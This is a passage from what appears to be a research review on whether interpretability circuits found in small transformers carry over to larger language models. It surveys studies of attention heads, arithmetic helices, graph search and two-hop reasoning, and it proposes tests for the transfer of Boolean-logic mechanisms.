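- **Development:** they appear after a similar amount of training.
- **Relation:** they work with other components in the same way, as an induction head works with an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configuration:** they occupy a similar region of the model's weights or activations.

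Trott holds that two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same. To share an algorithm, their parts must also be related in the same way, because an algorithm is a set of jobs done in a certain order.

To try out the framework, Trott studied previous-token heads. The score for each head is the average attention it gives to the token just before the current one:

R = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

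where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it and n is the number of tokens. The test covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each, at 16 points in training.

Strong previous-token heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The layer where the heads formed was much less consistent. Even among the nine 14M models, they tended to form in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

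Any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The timing may also match because the models were trained on the same text. Trott measured where the heads attend, not whether the models rely on them, so these results don't establish that the heads serve the same function.

### The same algorithm with different heads

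Tigges and colleagues did test function. They traced circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured behaviour in models of up to 12 billion, on four tasks:

- **Indirect object identification:** completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
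- **Gendered pronouns:** completing "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".
- **Subject-verb agreement:** continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".

For each model and many points in training, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached their 80% threshold, using at most 5% of the model's connections. They examined the algorithm over time only for indirect object identification, which has three steps:

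1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that John appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this to steer later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of John.

To check a step, the researchers disrupted the influence of the heads responsible for it and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting every head that could have influenced the same point. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in step 3. It stayed fairly stable through training once the circuit had formed.

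The individual heads in the circuit were less stable. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one after 30 billion, when other heads took over that role. The circuit also varied a little with model size, since the 160M model's circuit lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Larger models tended to have larger circuits, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so a correlation of 0.6 could easily arise by chance.

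This is the best evidence that an algorithm can survive a large change in size, in this case by a factor of about 18. The main weakness is that Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could manage, and the larger models ended up no better at them. If a task is that simple, there may be only one sensible way to do it. The researchers think that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may show different trends. A 70B model is also 25 times the size of a 2.8B one. The 6.9B and 12B models learned indirect object identification more slowly than the mid-sized models did, at about the pace of the 160M model. Their circuits would have taken too much compute to trace, so nobody knows whether those differ too.

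A smaller comparison shows that a circuit can reappear with an important change. Researchers first described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all of its component types in GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large. One type, the negative mover head, lowers the score of any name it attends to. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend to all the names, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. In GPT-2 medium, the head attends only to the second mention of the subject, so it lowers only that name's score and directly helps the model choose the correct name. It had more effect on the choice than any other head.

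### Differences between models of the same size

If models of equal size use different circuits, a difference between a small model and a large one may not be due to size. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional transformers trained on different data. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total, but it sends each token through only 8 of its 64 sub-networks, or experts.

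Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows how this changed accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

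A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu also tested greater-than comparisons, sequences such as days of the week, and matching people to cities. No two of the 12 task-model combinations shared the same main cause at a similar strength.

The Pythia column seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppressors carried out most of the final step in this family. Different methods probably explain much of the conflict. Tigges and colleagues measured how much those heads contributed directly to the output, while Xu disabled five heads and let the rest of the model respond. When Xu disabled the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and Pythia began to favour the wrong name. So the name movers seem to contribute, but other heads can compensate for their loss. The 82-point drop is also hard to interpret, because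 previous-token heads sit in early layers and supply information to many later ones, so disabling them may damage far more than this circuit.

Xu also found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time. This result is harder to reconcile with earlier work, because researchers first found the circuit in that model. A difference in the prompts may explain the discrepancy.

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) attributes much of the variation to the type of attention. Every head in Pythia has its own queries, keys and values, while each group of query heads in Qwen2.5 shares one set of keys and values. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to fail before a model lost 80% of its performance.

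| Model | Indirect object identification | Copying from repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 |

Models from different families differ much more than models of different sizes within a family. Part of this gap comes from how heads are counted, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that use it. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also had different training data.

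Size still had an effect within Qwen2.5. The most important head for indirect object identification was in the last layer of the 0.5B model but in the first layer of the two larger ones. The circuit may have moved, or the larger models may depend heavily on their first layer for everything, in which case disabling the head impaired the model generally. Venkatesh's control, disabling a random head in a middle layer, can't distinguish the two explanations. Disabling other heads in the first layer would have been more informative.

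### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, asked whether a small model's circuit helps to find the one in a larger model. They gave each attention head and MLP in the small model a score for its importance to a task. A learned matrix W then converts these scores into predicted scores for the large model:

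predicted scores = small model's scores × W

W links 528 components in Llama-3 1B to 700 in Llama-3 3B. To train it, the researchers ran the larger model on a counterfactual prompt, moved each component's activation back towards its original value in proportion to the component's predicted importance, and adjusted W to recover the original output. They added a penalty to discourage solutions that mark every component as important.

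The key test used a W trained on five tasks to predict the circuit for a sixth. The researchers kept the highest-ranked components of the 3B model, measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes, and calculated the area under the faithfulness curve. They compared the result with direct attribution, which scores the 3B model's components without using the small model.

| Task | Random W | Direct attribution | Predicted from the 1B model |
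|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Easier science questions | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Harder science questions | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The predictions beat direct attribution on average only because of arithmetic, where direct attribution did no better than a random matrix. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.44 and the predictions averaged 0.41, which is still respectable for a circuit found without any training on the task. The small model's scores helped the predictions, since shuffling them cut the average to about 0.30.

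On multiple choice, the best predictions recovered 103% of direct attribution's score when the target was the 3B model, but only 45–50% when it was Llama-3 8B. The percentage fell mainly because direct attribution's score rose from 0.47 to 1.02. The predictions scored about the same as before, at 0.51 from the 1B model and 0.46 from the 3B model. The drop is therefore weak evidence that small and large models grow less alike as the gap in size widens. Within Qwen2.5, the predictions recovered only 28–33%, and a sixfold gap in size gave a slightly better result than a twofold one.

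Shao and colleagues' method also needs repeated access to the large model, because it learns W from interventions on that model. A successful prediction shows that the important components of the two models correspond in a regular way, but not that corresponding components perform the same function.

### Evidence from models with 70 billion parameters

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful circuit study at this size and one of the oldest. It examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice exam questions. The model has to work out which answer is right and then find the letter that labels it. The researchers studied only how it finds the letter.

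They found that 45 of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs produced 80% of the total direct effect in favor of the right letter. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a question with a different answer recovered nearly all of the model's performance on that other question. Some of the 45 were "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it. These heads seem to attend to a token that is both a label and the Nth item in a list, after earlier components have computed N.

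Several findings remained unexplained:

- When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the "Nth item" account predicted the heads' behaviour only in part.
- The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Later layers may tone down a score that is too high, but the researchers didn't test this.
- Patching gave confusing results when they separated the questions by correct letter. They suspect that backup components were compensating for the patched ones.

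Lieberum and colleagues' study shows that the methods work on a 70B model. It doesn't show whether a small model's circuit reappears there, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task. The 7B model chose the right letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the 70B model scored 68%. Size may not be the underlying reason for this gap. The researchers think the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because it is hard to learn.

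One part of the Chinchilla circuit seems to have a counterpart in a smaller model. A head in layer 24 of Chinchilla moves information about the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it. In a task about the colours of objects, Merullo and colleagues found heads with a similar role in GPT-2 medium, which is about 1/200 the size of Chinchilla. They called these heads "content gatherers", a term from the Chinchilla study. But the tasks differ and nobody has measured how similar the heads are, so the findings at most suggest that the two models share a mechanism.

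Two papers from January 2026 compare models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with models of 70 billion more directly, but neither is reliable enough to settle the question. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report an overlap of 0.82 between the modular arithmetic circuits of Llama 7B and Llama 70B. Like Rai and colleagues, they define overlap as the fraction of connections in either circuit that appear in both. By their own count, the smaller circuit has 3,412 connections and the larger has 8,923, so the overlap could be at most 3,412 / 8,923, or 0.38, even if the larger circuit contained every connection in the smaller one. They must therefore have calculated the reported figure another way, perhaps by leaving out unmatched connections. Their method also ignores attention heads, and they acknowledge that their validation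 is partly circular.

The other is Anderson's study, which reported the 45% drop in dimensions for legal reasoning. Anderson measured dimensions at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the result describes how the model represents the question. The 8B model's figure for legal reasoning, 501 dimensions, is the same as the figure for mathematics at both model sizes. Three of the eight values are therefore identical, which suggests the procedure has a ceiling that would make the size of the drop meaningless.

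### Attribution graphs in commercial models

In the best-known circuit research on a commercial model, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size the company hasn't disclosed. They built a substitute for the model's MLPs out of units called features, each ideally standing for one concept, and traced which features influenced which on a single prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas helped produce the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

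This is good evidence that a large commercial model can compute an intermediate answer internally and use it to answer a question in ordinary English. It is less informative about the logic circuits found in smaller models, because Anthropic's graphs took the attention patterns as given and couldn't explain why a head attended to particular tokens. Selecting which tokens to attend to is most of what the rule-locating heads in Gemma-2-9B do. The researchers also wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

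Barez and colleagues warn that the substitute can produce the same output as the original model through different computations, so a researcher may find features and circuits that don't exist in the original. They report that training a substitute for a 9B model can already take thousands of hours of GPU time, and they consider detailed circuit discovery impractical for the largest models. Many of those models are also mixtures of experts, which complicates patching because changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use.

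### Why size could change the mechanism

Any model with too few layers, like the three-layer logic model, has to combine steps or use a different method. If a deeper model evaluated a Boolean tree level by level, the small model's circuit would be a poor guide to the deeper model's, even if both did well on easy trees.

A larger model also has many more possible circuits. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, and Chinchilla has 5,120 in 80 layers. The number of pairs in which one head can feed another in a later layer rises from about 508,000 to 12.9 million. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, concludes that inspecting heads one by one becomes infeasible at this scale. Extra heads can serve as backups for each other, so researchers who disable one head at a time can more easily miss a mechanism.

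The effect of a wider residual stream is harder to predict. The stream has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3 8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1 70B, so the larger model has more room to keep intermediate values apart. But models can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap (superposition). According to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, larger models may do this more because they have more features to store. On a Boolean tree, extra room might let a model keep finished values readily available instead of compressing them, but nobody has looked for the geometric pulse in a 70B model.

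### How much of this evidence concerns logic?

Very little of the evidence on this question involves Boolean logic. The tasks in these comparisons mostly involve names, years, verbs, arithmetic, science questions and multiple-choice letters. Uddin and colleagues list parity among their tasks but give no results for it. Anderson planned to include a logic benchmark, but the data extraction failed. The widest comparison of circuits that apply AND or OR in pretrained models is still the one between the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma-2.

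The evidence is more relevant to how models find the rule and fact they need than to how they apply a logical operator. Much of Gemma-2-9B's logic circuit finds and copies tokens, and the indirect-object circuit consists of similar operations. In Pythia, the indirect-object circuit kept its main steps from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A 70B model therefore probably has heads that can find the relevant rule and fact, although they might be in different places and have several backups. But in every task for which researchers have traced a circuit across a wide range of model sizes, the model can succeed without combining two truth values, so these tasks don't show whether the mechanism for applying an operator reappears in larger models.

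## How well have findings from other synthetic tasks carried over?

Researchers have drawn conclusions about large language models from small ones that shift letters, add numbers, search graphs or link two facts. Later experiments tested several of these conclusions on pretrained models, with mixed results. These results give some idea of how well findings from Boolean logic tasks might carry over, since there is less direct evidence for those tasks.

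### Shifting letters

One operation replaces each letter of a word with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet, which turns BIRD into OVEQ. Another moves each letter one position to the right and the last letter to the front, which turns BIRD into DBIR. A two-step problem specifies two operations, and the model writes the result of the first before the final answer. Applying these operations in order gives BIRD → OVEQ → QOVE.

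Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems like this with four-letter strings. They then tested them on pairs of operations missing from the training data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Written step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, letters | Letters, letters | 100% | 100% |
| The other three pairs | Letters, letters | 100% | 0.01% |
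| The other three pairs | Positions, positions | 100% | 0.01% |
| Letters, positions | Positions, letters | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, the order of the operations does not affect the final answer, so the model reached the right answer even though it wrote the steps in the order it had learned. The researchers conclude that chain of thought is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from the training data.

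The two scores of 0.01% are about what a model would score if it used the wrong operation in the second step every time, since the two operations give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 possible strings (0.006%), such as ANAN. The training data encouraged this mistake because it left out "letters, letters". Every initial letter shift was therefore followed by a position shift, so the model could ignore the second instruction. With only two operations, leaving out any one pair creates a shortcut of this kind.

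The models recovered quickly when the researchers fine-tuned them on about 0.015% of the missing problems, or roughly 70 examples if that is a share of all the strings. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch rather than true generalization. But 70 examples are far too few for the models to have memorized the remaining answers. For new pairs of familiar operations, the model could probably already do both steps and only had to learn to read the second instruction.

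The obvious objection to the first version of the study is that its models were too small for the findings to apply reliably to large ones. The standard model had four layers and vectors of 32 numbers, with about 50,000 parameters, not counting its vocabulary. The researchers got similar results with other sizes and wrote that the principles extended to large pretrained models.

In a revised version, Zhao and colleagues add models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. On new combinations of familiar operations, they report 8.52% for LLaMA3-8B and 0.01% for Qwen3-14B. After training on two-step problems, both models scored 0% on one-step problems and almost 0% on three-step ones. The failure therefore isn't limited to tiny models, but fine-tuning on such narrow data can teach a model of any size the same shortcut. These results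 don't show what the pretrained models could have done without fine-tuning.

In November 2026, Liang, Yuan and Zhou reported much better results on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. At each step, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations. The table shows accuracy by the number of steps in the test problem.

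| Trained on | Writes out steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step problems | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step problems | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step problems | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

In another test, the model saw one of the operations only in one-step training problems, never in a chain. It still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. Part of this success came from copying out the remaining operations and the current input. When the model no longer did this, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

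Liang and colleagues also proved that the error on a whole chain is at most a fixed multiple of the summed errors on its steps. The proof assumes that each step in the new problem resembles steps in the training data. The letter-shifting test does not meet this assumption, because the training data never contained a second letter shift after a first one. The two studies are therefore compatible. Models can combine familiar steps into new chains, but they may fail if the training data let them ignore an instruction.

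The steps in a long chain are not equally easy, though. A model that gets 91.8% of three-step problems right succeeds on about 97% of steps. At that rate it should solve 77% of nine-step problems, but the model trained on single steps solved only 22%, possibly because duplicating symbols makes the strings longer as the chain goes on.

### Adding numbers

Modular addition works like a clock. On a dial with ten positions, 7 + 8 goes past the top and ends at 5, the last digit of 15. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. It can do this with standard identities such as

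cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Researchers later called this the Clock algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three pretrained models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used ordinary addition of numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They found that nine quantities describe the vector for a number a quite well:

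- a itself
- cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Together these form a generalized helix: as a number increases, its representation moves along a line and around four circles. The circle with period T = 10 gives the last digit, and the one with T = 2 distinguishes odd from even. These periods suit decimal numbers but offer no advantage to a network trained to add modulo 113.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran the model on a problem with a different first number and patched in a vector built from the helix for the original number. They measured how much this raised the logit of the original answer. For comparison, they patched in the entire original vector and, separately, a general-purpose summary (PCA) with as many dimensions as the helix.

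| Task | Entire vector | Helix | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix recovers most of the effect for addition and subtraction. It does worse than PCA on three of the other tasks, so the model's vectors must contain useful numerical information that the helix leaves out. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, which is good evidence that the original result isn't just due to a helix being flexible enough to fit anything.

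The evidence that GPT-J adds by combining angles is less direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the helix for the sum compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm. But a model that represents every number on a helix would presumably represent the sum that way too, even if it computed the sum by another method.

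Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded instead that the same three models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". In their account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns and raise the logits of answers that fit, and the correct answer ends up with the highest logit because many neurons raise it. For example, one neuron in layer 30 promotes the tokens "5", "05" and "005", and the researchers classify it by the digit pattern of the result and by whether the result lies between 4 and 6.

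The two accounts can probably be reconciled at the level of single neurons. A neuron that responds when the result ends in 5 is responding to one position on the circle with T = 10, and one that responds to a range of results could be responding to positions on the line or on the circle with T = 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that helices describe the inputs to individual neurons in GPT-J. Neither study settles whether these neurons together carry out a single procedure that works for any pair of numbers or a collection of rules that doesn't cover every pair.

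Even small transformers trained on modular addition don't all use the same algorithm, and some use one called the Pizza algorithm. So the representation of numbers on circles has carried over to pretrained models, but it is uncertain whether the algorithm has.

### Searching a graph

Alice is a mammal. If she is a mammal, she has fur, and if she has fur, she sheds. If she is a mammal, she is warm-blooded, and if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver. What is the next step in proving that Alice can shiver?

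The answer is that she is warm-blooded, but a model has to look two steps ahead to determine that the rule about fur does not lead to it. This distance is called the lookahead. The problem contains no AND, OR or XOR, and is equivalent to finding a path through a graph with a vertex for each statement and an arrow for each rule.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on such graphs. Randomly generated graphs rarely need much lookahead, and models trained on them failed on problems that did. A six-layer model trained on a set where every lookahead was equally common was almost perfect at lookaheads of up to 20. A model trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 could solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no higher.

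The successful models use a method the researchers call path merging. Each vertex's vector stores the set of vertices reachable from it. If vertex 3 is in the set for vertex 1, and vertex 5 is in the set for vertex 3, the next layer can add 5 to the set for vertex 1. This happens at every vertex at once, so the sets can double in size with each layer. The researchers found the method in almost all the test problems they analysed, but did not find it in an untrained model.

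Training became much less reliable as the graphs grew, and the chance of learning the task fell to nearly zero for models with eight layers and vectors of 16 numbers. Larger models learned a partial solution faster, but Saparov and colleagues saw no relation between model size and the amount of training needed for the full solution. Having models write out the search made the task easier, but they still struggled with larger graphs. The researchers concluded that scale was unlikely to produce robust search, although they said much larger models might behave differently.

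Training these small models went much as before when the researchers replaced the arrows with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". But every rule followed the same template, and each model learned only one of the two formats, so the experiment doesn't show that one model can use the same mechanism for both.

Theory suggests that the same training set may teach different things to models of different depths. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that decides whether two vertices are connected. With L layers, the model can handle graphs whose connected vertices are at most 3^L edges apart. Training on graphs within this limit pushes it towards the correct algorithm, while training on graphs beyond it pushes it towards a shortcut based on how many edges each vertex has.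 The same graphs could therefore teach a two-layer model the shortcut and a three-layer model the algorithm. If this is also true of Boolean trees, a shallow model's shortcut would be a poor guide to what a deeper model learns from the same trees.

Depth also matters when a model writes out its search. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that two layers are enough to search a graph one step at a time and backtrack from dead ends. With k ≥ 3 layers, a transformer can also look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before each move, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. They also proved that a simplified two-layer model can learn the basic search from suitable data. Commercial models have many more layers than this, so limited depth is unlikely to explain their failures on moderately long searches.

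### Large models on the same task

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used graph problems to test pretrained models that reason at length. On an existing benchmark, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but the average lookahead was below 2. On new graphs with lookaheads of up to 800, accuracy fell abruptly, usually at a lookahead of around 100 to 200. In 15 of 20 cases where R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path, it had at some point overlooked an arrow that was in the prompt.

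Accuracy fell sooner when the prompts expressed the same graphs as sentences about people with invented properties. The drop began between lookaheads of 10 and 64, even though the models had to name only the next step instead of the whole path. The change in wording may not be the only cause, because the prose prompts were also much longer and full of unfamiliar words such as "appddi".

Newer models still have trouble with long searches. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) hid networks of real citations in prompts of 200,000 tokens and asked questions such as whether one paper was connected to another. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% on paths of 8 papers to 54% on paths of 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 83% and 87% up to 16 papers, then fell to 59% at 32. Each setting had at most 100 questions, and the study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

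Some of the weaker models seem to stop searching early. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the connected paper from a list 68% of the time. When the list also included the option that none of the papers was connected, which was never correct, its accuracy fell to 14% and it wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 97% even with the extra option.

Large models therefore search much further than the small ones, but their accuracy still falls as the search gets longer. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from size, because the large models were also trained differently and wrote out their reasoning. It also doesn't show that the large models use path merging. R1's written reasoning looks like a different method, since it lists the arrows from one vertex and then follows them. None of these studies looked for path merging inside a large model.

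### Linking two facts

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied a shorter search. For example, if A is the father of B, and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. The task is difficult because the prompt also contains other pairs of facts, such as "D is the father of E" and "E is the father of F".

They trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on prompts containing five such chains. For the first 400 steps or so, it learned to pick one of the five possible endpoints at random. It excluded the people in the middle of each chain because they appeared both as a child and as a parent, and these two signals cancelled out. After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly towards 100%, and the model now worked in sequence:

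1. In the first layer, each child's token copies the name of the parent.
2. In the second, the token for A finds the child whose parent is A, and copies the name B.
3. In the third, it uses B to find C.

Llama2-7B behaved as the small model did in its guessing stage. Adding one distracting chain halved the probability it gave to the correct answer, and it gave nearly the same probability to the wrong endpoint. The researchers predicted that fine-tuning would teach it the sequential method, which works with any number of distracting chains. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain, after which it did well even with four.

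Guo and colleagues call this strong evidence that the mechanism carries over, but it consists only of Llama's answers, and any method that follows the correct chain would pass the same test. A probability split between two endpoints shows that the model couldn't choose between them, but not how it found them. Some pretrained models of this size also don't guess at random when there is a distraction. With worked examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B usually found the right one of two rules in Hong and colleagues' Boolean problems.

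### Why some findings carried over better

Number circles are the best case of transfer here, and they are useful for predicting ordinary text. Dates, prices and sums all use decimal numbers, and a model that tracks last digits will predict them better. The ability to do very long searches probably helps much less with predicting text. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that lookaheads of 100 were at or above the 99th percentile in several collections of real graphs, and half the proofs in one mathematical collection had no more than about 16 lines. Few documents require evaluating 31 nested operators, which is another reason to expect that skill to transfer less than finding a relevant rule or fact.

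Findings about failure rates carry over less well than findings about representations. When a model fails depends on its training data, the prompt and whether it can write out its steps, as the contrast between the two studies of letters and strings shows. The number helix appears in both Pythia-6.9B, which gets about 77% of sums right, and Llama3.1-8B, which gets 98%. A small model's accuracy on Boolean trees is therefore a poor predictor of a large model's, even if the two represent truth values in a similar way.

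Addition is also the only one of these tasks on which researchers changed the internal activations of pretrained models to test the proposed mechanism. As a result, both sides of the dispute over heuristics make claims about the same neurons, and further experiments could decide between them. The studies of large models on search and two-hop reasoning compare only answers and written reasoning. The work on Boolean logic goes further than these studies, because Hong and colleagues and Chen and colleagues intervened in pretrained models of 7 billion parameters or more.

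## How can transfer be tested?

"The mechanism carries over to larger models" is too vague to test, because almost any similarity would support it. Take the geometric pulse, in which an intermediate answer becomes easy to separate when a model needs it. A testable version of the claim is that when a model evaluates a node of a Boolean tree, the values of that node's two children become easier to separate than those of nodes it isn't using, and the model relies on that separation to get the node right. Three results would count against it:

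- The children's values don't become easier to separate at that point.
- The values of unrelated nodes become just as easy to separate.
- Disturbing the separation doesn't change what the model writes.

Researchers should write these down, with a threshold for each, before they start, because a large model has dozens of layers and many tokens to check, and a few will show a rise by chance. They should also run the whole test on the original model first. Chun and colleagues haven't tried the third part on Ministral 3 8B, so there is no causal finding to transfer yet.

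### Changing one thing at a time

The eligibility task changed the logical problem as well as the wording, so if the pulse had disappeared, nobody could have said which change was responsible. A better series would start from one set of trees and change a single property in each version:

| Property | Starting version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | E AND S | "She has a job and she is a student" |
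| Order | The prompt fixes the order of the steps | The model chooses the order |
| Grouping | Brackets show what belongs together | "Employed or a student and over 40" |
| Knowledge | The prompt states that Texas is in the United States | The model has to supply this fact |
| Size | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B |

Accuracy will still differ between versions, which can be mistaken for a difference in mechanism. In the free-text eligibility task, Qwen2.5-7B made far more mistakes than Ministral, so a weaker average pulse in Qwen might only reflect those mistakes. Researchers can compare only the problems that both models solved completely, but most of these will be easy. They should therefore also give the better model harder trees until its accuracy matches the weaker model's. If the two comparisons disagree, difficulty probably affects the result.

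The published results should include versions with no pulse, interventions with no effect, and answers that the researchers had to leave out. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a pulse appeared in three models out of three or three out of twenty.

### The same trees in a 72B model

Qwen2.5 is a convenient family for testing the effect of model size because its 14B model has already shown the pulse on Boolean trees. Researchers could give the 72B model the same 256 height-5 trees and the same prompt. They should also test the 32B model, because its residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, like the 14B model's, while the 72B model's has 8,192. Width therefore couldn't explain any change in the pulse between the 14B and 32B models.

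These models have different numbers of layers, so researchers need to match layers by relative depth. Chun and colleagues chose layers from 54% of the way up (layer 26 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B) to 71% (layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). That range corresponds to layers 43 to 57 of the 80 in the 72B model. But a mechanism may not keep its relative depth, since Trott found that even models of the same size can form similar heads in different layers. Researchers should therefore choose the layer using a separate set of trees and publish the results for every layer.

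#### Why raw capacity values can mislead

Each measurement needs a baseline with shuffled labels. Researchers keep the activations, reassign the Trues and Falses to the trees at random, and recalculate the manifold capacity, perhaps 100 times. It is best to group the trees by their operator at the node in question (AND, OR or XOR) and shuffle within each group. Each operator then keeps its share of Trues, so the operator alone can't raise the real capacity above the baseline.

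With random labels, D problems give a capacity of about 4/D, so halving the number of problems doubles the capacity. Without this baseline, a change in the number of problems can be mistaken for a change in the model.

Width causes a different difficulty. In an invented example, the centres of the True and False groups lie 16 units either side of the origin, and the vectors vary around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. A rule that reads only the direction between the centres would make practically no errors in any of these cases:

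| Dimensions | Problems | Capacity, real labels | Capacity, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 256 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 4,096 | 128 | 0.080 | 0.031 |
| 8,192 | 256 | 0.040 | 0.016 |

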